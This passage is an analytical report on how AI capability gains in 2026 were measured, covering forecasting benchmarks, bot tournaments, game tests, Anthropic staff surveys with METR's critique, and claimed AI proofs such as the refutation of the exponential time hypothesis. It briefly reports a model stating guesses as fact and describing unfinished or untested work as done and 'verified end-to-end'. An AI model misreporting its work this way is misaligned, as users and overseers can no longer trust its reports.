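Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 averaged by an overconfident one who says 90%. But the overconfident forecaster gets the better score on about 70% of such questions. The better forecaster's average lead only reaches twice its typical random error after about 80 questions. The best forecasters differ by much less, so it takes even more questions to tell them apart.

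The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which tests AI models on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and inflation rates. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. The events haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. FRI compares the models with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

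*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a forecasting score of 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as models overtook it. The best model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

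By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The systems reached this level four months earlier than the straight-line trend predicted, but well within the prediction's interval, so the result doesn't break the trend. Some of the gain came from the harness, since the models tested in 2025 had only a basic prompt and no access to news.

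A comparison with few questions can miss a real difference, so "indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so FRI has to compare them with current systems indirectly, which it admits gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

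### Copying the crowd

Models can also score well without much forecasting skill. Most systems tested on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions receive the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with these prices at 0.994.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates what a system would score on ForecastBench's Brier Index if it only repeated the price. Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% earns a 50.

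| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of ordinary models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have done better to submit it unchanged as their forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw.

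Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, but luck might. Among 527 forecasters, a few will probably seem to beat the market by chance, and after correcting for this, Dominus found none that clearly beat it. Dominus also tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reason is less convincing for Cassi, which FRI singled out for leading the same leaderboard.

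In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by a point, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Their score had dropped by 4.7 points because the questions had become harder and the index doesn't fully adjust for that. Scores from different months therefore can't show how much the AI systems improved.

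How AI systems compare with superforecasters also depends on the type of question. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, two months before FRI announced parity overall. Doing well on these questions mostly takes looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions are supposed to need more judgement, but Good Judgment points out that some don't, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

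### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting site, hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots they compete against, which prevents one kind of copying. The table gives the average score of a team of the best bots against a team of ten professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
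|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals for a year, then almost caught up. Metaculus gives 95% intervals of −28.6 to −11.4 for the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 for spring 2026, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole change. There is no comparison from the time between those seasons, so we can't tell whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

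As late as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that ordinary models with a standard prompt would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate that a good forecasting harness is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. One of Metaculus's own simple bots won in early 2025, but all of them missed the top ten in spring 2026, which also suggests that the harness has become more important.

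On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

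The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contests, though it got more attention. It has only about fifty questions, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Only two of spring's ten best humans and two of its best bots were in the top ten again halfway through the summer. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which should help a bot that can check the news at any hour.

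The bots' main advantage may come from doing more research rather than from better judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster thinks that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while a model can do a week's research in half an hour. He still considers the model's judgement generally worse than a person's. If he is right, better forecasts are evidence of better decisions but not necessarily of a new kind of ability.

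### From a forecast to a decision

Someone making a decision needs to know what would happen under each option. A shop owner deciding whether to open on Sundays cares more about how that would change her sales than about next year's total. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested such conditional questions about a year before the article, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

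These forecasts are hard to score because only one option is tried. FRI addresses this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can't rerun a shop, but they can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how much that decision mattered.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup and recorded their reasoning. It found that 68% of them would have ended up with more money with the same forecasts if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities.

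Stair AI also says that in 24% of cases, agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported. That isn't always a mistake. If an agent gives a team a 30% chance of winning and the market price implies 20%, a bet on that team is good value even though the team probably won't win.

### Money as a score

Money seems to be a natural unit for scoring decisions because people already care about it. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation, gives a model $500 and a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and its score depends on what the business is worth at the end.

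In the first results, the best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders they had already placed, or got stuck on an imaginary problem and rarely recovered. Each decision was easy, so the difficulty was mostly in staying consistent over months of simulated time. Those models are now very old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

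Andon Café, which Epoch AI describes as a real café owned and operated by an AI agent, is far more realistic than a simulation but harder to learn from, because it can't be rerun under the same conditions. Its revenue depends on the location, weather and staff as well as the agent, and two agents can't run the same café in the same month. If people rarely had to step in, a profitable year would be good evidence that the agent had crossed a capability threshold, but poor evidence that it was better than an agent whose café had failed. Epoch AI expects such tests to become repeated case studies, which would reduce the effect of luck.

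Betting profits are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, while the start-up FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months. But FutureSearch came fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, and Preseen didn't make the top five. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by the same amount again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. A later system could therefore earn far less even if it were much better at forecasting.

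### Learning from repeated play

Strategy games have clear rules and researchers can replay them, but it is hard to tell from the final result which decisions were good. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Civilization V, where a game lasts hundreds of turns. They trained a separate program to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game at every turn. This scores players throughout the game, though a program trained on past games could undervalue a good strategy it has never seen.

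Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from their own decisions. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a long board game about exploring a wilderness, and can take notes as it goes. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It is also played almost entirely with cards, so weak spatial reasoning isn't much of a disadvantage.

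Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They played reasonably well from the start but stayed far below expert humans.

This matters for the depth of a gain because an average score can't distinguish skill a model already had from skill it acquires. A player who scores 40 in every game has the same average as one who improves steadily from 20 to 60, but we would expect the second to be much better after another 30 games. Chollet's definition of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, concerns this kind of improvement. A model that could improve in this way would also be harder to test for safety, since its results before release wouldn't show how capable it might become in use.

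In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Finding the card was good play under the game's rules. But a perfect score leaves no room for improvement, so the result shows only that Astra found a weakness in this game, not that it learns from experience.

New models play strategy games better than old ones. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports, gives results for the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. A few months earlier, leading models could barely win. They now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Developers achieved these gains by training successive models, whereas a single model playing Earthborne Rangers barely improved over 30 rounds of practice.

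### Working out what the user wants

A good decision also depends on having the right goal, and people rarely state theirs in full. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and many early users found it excellent at hard problems but bad at working out what they wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews models in his newsletter, thezvi, said it had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, said nobody on its 30-person team loved Astra. Its staff found it stopped too early when asked to build something from start to finish.

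Other people were delighted. One said Astra had finished a maths project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5, and another called it the smartest model he had ever used. Most of the praise was for its work on difficult, well-defined problems, which is consistent with the complaints. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

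These are impressions, and Mowshowitz chose which ones to quote. People may also need time to learn how to instruct a new model. One user found Astra almost unusable because it refused his requests, then liked it after an update.

The closest thing to a measurement partly contradicts the complaints. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best score of 9.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. But a model can ask for permission before every step without understanding what the user wants.

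A better test would give models vague requests from people who had privately written down what they wanted, then have those people judge the results. If Astra did worse than older models on this test but better on hard problems, that would be strong evidence of a shape change, which is only plausible for now.

### Whether decisions have kept pace with problem-solving

Forecasting has probably come closest to keeping pace. Between 2024 and 2026, the best systems went from clearly worse than professional forecasters to roughly as good, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that models have improved at learning from experience, and no good measure of whether they have become better at understanding what people want.

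It's hard to be more exact than this because nobody knows how high forecasting scores can go. A model can eventually solve every sound problem on a maths test, but no forecaster can get a perfect Brier score on events that really are uncertain. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human performance is already near the limit. If they are right, forecasting scores will soon level off even if the models' judgement keeps improving. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year whether scores will keep rising past the human level.

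## Surveys of staff, users and experts

The early verdicts on GPT-6.2 Astra came from people who chose to comment, and a reviewer picked which of them to quote. Surveys avoid some of this selection by putting the same question to a whole group. Surveys can also cover things no test does, such as whether a model could do a colleague's job. But the answers are still opinions, and a small change in the question or the group can shift them a lot.

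### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully take over the work of an entry-level researcher. For earlier models, the company could cite research tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Survey respondents judged whether three months of work on the harness and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

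Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more optimistic answers. Several had also given answers that conflicted with that optimism, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered. It reported the final result as none out of 16.

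The choice of respondents probably mattered too. Anthropic had run such surveys before, including one in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, published with the model). Those surveys focused on heavy users, while this one deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles. Heavy users know a model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than the heavy users had.

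### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 1% or at 49%. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

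The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also worried about the follow-up, because Anthropic only questioned people whose answers implied a higher risk. Follow-up of this kind can only lower the count of such answers. Suppose 20 people take a survey, four of whom think a model could do the job, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Seven people then answer "yes", made up of three of the four who believe it and four of the other 16. If the company talks to those seven and clears up every misunderstanding, three are left. That is closer to the true count of four than seven was, but it is too low because nobody talked to the person who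 wrongly answered "no".

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. METR thinks the accurate summary is that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

The respondents worked for the company whose obligations depended on their answers. They might have understated the model's capabilities to avoid delaying a release, or overstated them out of pride in the model they built. The review wasn't fully independent either, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR reports that nothing was redacted.

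METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a field of research.

### Whether staff saw a leap in Mythos Preview

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a similar survey of 18 people. Anthropic didn't follow up on the answers this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first answers to each survey.

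| First answer | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Likely (Opus 4.6) or even odds (Mythos Preview) after three months of work | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

The share in the first two rows is 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview. Staff responses to this question show no advance, although Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities as substantially beyond those of any model it had trained before.

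The surveys are far too small to rule out an advance. If we treat the respondents as a random sample of staff, the 95% intervals are about 11% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and 10% to 54% for Mythos Preview. Surveys of this size would miss even a doubling of the true share about half the time.

Respondents also estimated how much the models raised their productivity. The median respondent thought that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, with answers ranging from 1.3 to 8 times. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was about four times. These figures suggest a large gain, but we shouldn't conclude that the benefit doubled, because they are different kinds of average and may come from different people.

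Both results could be right if Mythos Preview was much faster at the tasks people gave it but still couldn't do the same parts of the job. In both surveys, staff complained that the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks on its own, didn't understand the organisation's priorities and lacked taste. This is modest evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't replace a researcher, even if it helped researchers a great deal.

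The Opus 4.6 survey also asked about the size of the gain, and none of the 16 respondents rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Yet METR's estimated time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Sixteen people's impressions can't overturn that estimate, but the estimate is noisy, and the survey is another reason not to treat the doubling as a large gain in capability.

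More specific questions would probably reveal more about a model's limits than a single question about whether it could replace a whole person. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes an extended version of the Mythos survey in which staff were almost evenly split on whether the model could handle ambiguous week-long tasks, but thought it would probably manage well-defined ones.

### From opinions to records of use

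By June, Anthropic was supporting its staff's judgement with examples of failures. It searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. In one case, it told a user that a rebuilt reporting tool was "verified end-to-end", but the tool failed when the user immediately ran it.

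People can check examples like this, which makes them more useful than an unexplained opinion. But Claude did the initial search for problems and may have missed some. Anthropic also didn't count how often its researchers make comparable mistakes, so the error rate of about 5% for unchecked guesses doesn't show how far the model was from replacing a researcher.

In July, the AI research section of the Claude Opus 5 system card reported no staff survey on whether the model could replace researchers. Anthropic still relied heavily on its experience of using the model to conclude that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company also noted that staff had adopted the model less than Anthropic would have expected if Opus 5 were a much bigger practical advance than its test scores suggested.

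I think the models people choose to use are a better test than their opinions, because people who choose the wrong tool waste their own time. But people also choose models for their speed or out of habit, so these choices don't measure capability alone. Outsiders can't check the figures because Anthropic, citing competition, publishes little of this data.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's doubts about staff surveys come partly from its 2025 trial of AI coding tools. In the trial, 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they already contributed to, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time.

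| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it (95% interval 2% to 39% more time). Even after weeks of practice on projects they knew well, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had cut the time by a fifth.

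This could happen because a developer does each task only once, so she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel like less work than writing it, even if it takes longer.

The coding tools used in the trial are now outdated. METR started another trial in August 2025. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates and that it needed a different trial design.

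METR is still sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, and even more sceptical that they can judge what a model they have barely used could do with a better harness. Anthropic's staff had to make that second judgement when they answered the question about replacing researchers.

The developers' estimates were too favourable by a factor of about 1.5, but we can't use that factor to correct other self-reports, because nothing suggests that it applies to other people or newer models. If it did apply equally to every model, the error would cancel out in comparisons between them. But users might overestimate their gains more with a model that writes more confidently than its predecessor, or leaves them less to do while they wait. Self-reports could then show a large increase in usefulness that came entirely from how the work felt.

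Early enthusiasm for Mythos Preview faded in a similar way. In the first weeks, some of Anthropic's staff claimed it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people had overlooked.

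Combining surveys with other evidence can reduce these errors. In an earlier study of its staff, done when Claude Opus 4 was one of its best models, Anthropic combined a survey with interviews and records from its coding tool. Such records can show whether people use AI as they say they do, but finding out whether AI saves them time requires a comparison with similar work done without it.

### Using AI for part of a task

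Polls of the general public can ask what people use AI for. People are probably better at remembering whether they handed over a whole report or just asked for help with a paragraph than at estimating how much time they saved. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

This is some evidence that current systems haven't crossed a threshold in most people's everyday work. It's weak evidence about what the best systems can do, because many people use older models, and some work for employers that restrict what they may give to an AI. Others may not have tried handing over a whole task since an earlier model failed at it. Epoch AI would take a shift towards handing over whole tasks as a sign of greater disruption to jobs. That shift could come long after models become capable of the work, so even a sudden one wouldn't show that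 the latest release had caused it.

People's idea of a task may also change. Someone who used to ask AI to fix one paragraph of a report and now asks it to write the whole report might start to see the report as part of a larger project. She would still tell a pollster that she uses AI for part of a task, even though that part is now much larger. Pollsters could avoid this by asking about the same list of jobs each time, such as preparing a tax return or planning a week of lessons.

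### Expert forecasts and surprise

Researchers also survey experts about future models to record what informed people expect before a model comes out. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a best score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming contest problems. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, reached 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. The score might differ on other sets, but the experts seem to have underestimated the models.

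A surprise like this can come entirely from poor forecasting, though people often treat it as proof of a breakthrough. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points every year and a panel always predicts a rise of 10. The models will beat the forecast by four points every year, even though the pace of progress never changes. If the panel had predicted the index accurately for five years and then missed by four points, the surprise would be much better evidence of a trend break.

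The panel's experience looks more like the first case. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If experts' forecasts are usually too low, another result above them is weak evidence that something new has happened.

Reporting scores as percentages adds to the surprise. A rise from 14% to 33% more than doubles the score but is only about 1.1 logits. A forecaster who expects scores on a hard test to rise by a few percentage points a year can therefore greatly underestimate them, even if ability rises steadily.

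Beating a forecast is even weaker evidence of a change in kind. The forecast is a single average score, and a model can exceed it by solving more of the easier problems or by solving the same kinds of problem more reliably. To look for such a change, researchers could ask experts to forecast scores on easy and hard problems separately. If models matched the forecasts on the easy problems and far exceeded them on the hard ones, that would at least be a reason to examine the individual results. Experts could also name tasks that they think no model will complete by a certain date, which would make it easier to identify when models cross some thresholds.

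AI agents can exceed expectations across a whole kind of work and still fall short in another. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering far better than most of the study's collaborators had predicted, but the reviewers still rejected the agents' papers.

Experts' dates for artificial general intelligence are even harder to use as a gauge of progress. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). The definition is also very demanding, because AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

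Expert forecasts of when AI will outperform people can shift by decades depending on how that milestone is defined. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation should require nothing beyond its tasks, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how respondents interpreted the questions.

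Forecasts also become outdated quickly. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until 2026. The respondents answered only three months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and before almost all of the progress described in the previous sections. Their answers are a poor guide to what experts think now, but they are useful for checking what experts expected before that progress.

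## Public demonstrations and claimed discoveries

Forecasters also failed to foresee the mathematical results claimed in late 2026. In mid-November, they still expected the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, to be proved around 2035. A week later, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof. OpenAI and Anthropic had already claimed several other major results that autumn.

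If the proof is correct, a demonstration like this shows that AI systems can help produce such proofs, whatever they score on benchmarks. But one success is weak evidence of how a model would do on the next problem.

### What one success can hide

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

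P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Model that succeeds 0.1% of the time | Model that succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The weaker model is as likely to produce a newsworthy result with 1,000 attempts as the stronger one is with 100. When a company announces the first success of its kind, the cause could therefore be a better model or a bigger budget for attempts.

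When a new model makes a discovery, an older model might also have managed it if anyone had asked. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had made progress on the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised the possibility that a model already on the market could find the same result. If so, the mathematics would be just as good, but the result wouldn't show that the internal model had crossed a capability threshold.

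Demonstrations occasionally allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem he had wanted to prove since 2016. The theorem is about how quickly the chance of winning a game falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of it at once. A month earlier, Yuen had tried the problem with GPT-5.5, which made little progress. This is some evidence that OpenAI's newer system could do something GPT-5.5 couldn't, though Yuen, as a single professor, probably used far less computing power than OpenAI.

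### Six questions about a demonstration

The answers to six questions would fill in most of what a demonstration leaves out.

1. How did the developer choose the case? A problem that people named in advance is better evidence than one picked from a pile of successes.
2. How many attempts failed, on this problem and on others?
3. What did it cost?
4. What did people contribute, including the choice of problem and any hints?
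5. Who checked the result, and did they have a stake in it?
6. What was new?

In 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved several open problems that Erdős left behind. According to Topfi's *OpenAI researcher announced GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, a repost of an article in The Decoder, the model had only found published solutions that the owner of a website listing the problems didn't know about. The website listed a problem as "open" if its owner didn't know of a solution. The researchers retracted or amended their claims after the mathematician Thomas Bloom and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, criticised them.

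Finding a forgotten paper is still useful to a mathematician, but it is a success at searching the literature and is not evidence of whether the model can solve an open problem.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). These claims are a good test of the six questions because an unusual amount is known about how people checked them.

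The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a row of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting always works, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Thirty switches have about a billion settings, and sixty have about a billion billion.

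Cleverer methods than this exist, but in 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, states the proposal formally: there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches.

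The number c can be small. If it were 1/10, the time would double with every ten extra switches instead of every one, and the hypothesis would still be true. To refute it, someone has to find a method whose exponent, as a share of n, shrinks toward zero as the puzzles grow.

Both companies say their models found one. The running time in both papers is about:

2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

K is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the puzzle. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough puzzles this is smaller than 2^(cn) for any positive constant c.

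Computer scientists had relied on ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger version of it. NDTV, summarising an article in WIRED, reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov expects around 50 of his own papers to become irrelevant or need another look. Fortnow points out that the conclusions of such papers could still be true, but would need a new justification.

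### A faster method that nobody can use

The new methods do not help with puzzles of any realistic size. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) cites an outside estimate that OpenAI's method starts to beat brute force only beyond roughly 10^2,389 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

We can nearly reproduce that figure. The estimate is for a slightly slower running time that OpenAI has proved by machine, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The method then beats brute force when:

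K × (log log n)² < √log n

With natural logarithms, this happens beyond about 10^2,390 switches if K is 1, but only beyond about 10^25,000 if K is 2. The published estimate therefore seems to assume a convenient value for K, which could easily be larger. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives 10^10,000 as Anthropic's own figure for its method.

This doesn't count against the result as mathematics, because the hypothesis is about what happens as puzzles grow without limit. But it does mean that nobody can test the claim by running the algorithm and timing it, so the claim depends entirely on the proof.

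The result is also narrower than some headlines suggested. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to Fortnow, it doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem either, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

### Choice, failures, cost and human help

As far as the announcements show, nobody named ETH in advance as the test for these models. OpenAI was evidently trying its models on many problems, since Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, notes that an internal OpenAI model had already solved 372 problems from various areas of mathematics. A company that tries its models on hundreds of famous problems will announce the ones they solve.

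ETH may also have been easier to overturn than its fame suggests, because researchers who build on an assumption have little reason to spend years attacking it. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading expert on such algorithms, had long doubted ETH publicly and told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that he felt vindicated.

Still, both companies say their models found the result on the same day, 16 October. If the companies worked independently, as both claim, the result is unlikely to be a fluke by one model.

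Anthropic says that its model needed 14 million output tokens. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, Anthropic's 14 million tokens would cost $700. The figure doesn't show how many other attempts failed, on ETH or anything else, but a thousand failures of the same length would cost only $700,000.

Because the success was cheap, it is also possible to test whether the new model crossed a threshold. At the same price per attempt, it would cost about $70,000 to give the problem a hundred times, without web access, to a model released before the announcement. If that model never succeeded and the new one often did, the results would be much better evidence of a new ability than the proof itself.

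Anthropic also says that its model had "no human input". That presumably refers to the search for the algorithm, since somebody had to give the model a problem. It would help to know whether anyone told it to look for a refutation, which would have been a valuable hint because most of the field assumed that the hypothesis was true.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Both companies published their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the ones before it. This rules out the usual mistakes in long arguments, such as a forgotten special case.

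The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. If the definition of "3-SAT" or "running time" is slightly wrong, Lean will accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic acknowledges this in the notes to its proof and kept the file with the statement short so that people could read it. But AI models, mostly copies of the one that wrote the proof, compared the Lean version with the paper.

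OpenAI's machine-checked theorem is weaker than the one in its paper because it allows a slightly slower running time, but it would still refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Both companies' Lean proofs also use step counts on a theoretical machine, while their papers give running times for something closer to an ordinary computer.

Volunteers have dealt with some of these problems. Novaknown reports that Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand, though he didn't compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo, using tools written with Claude, announced on 6 November that he had connected the theoretical machine to the ordinary one for both proofs. Some of the connecting steps are still in prose, and he writes in his records that people have to judge by reading whether the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook one, since no theorem can settle it.

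Many experts seem convinced anyway. Fortnow wrote two days after the announcement that he hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

### The review by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams

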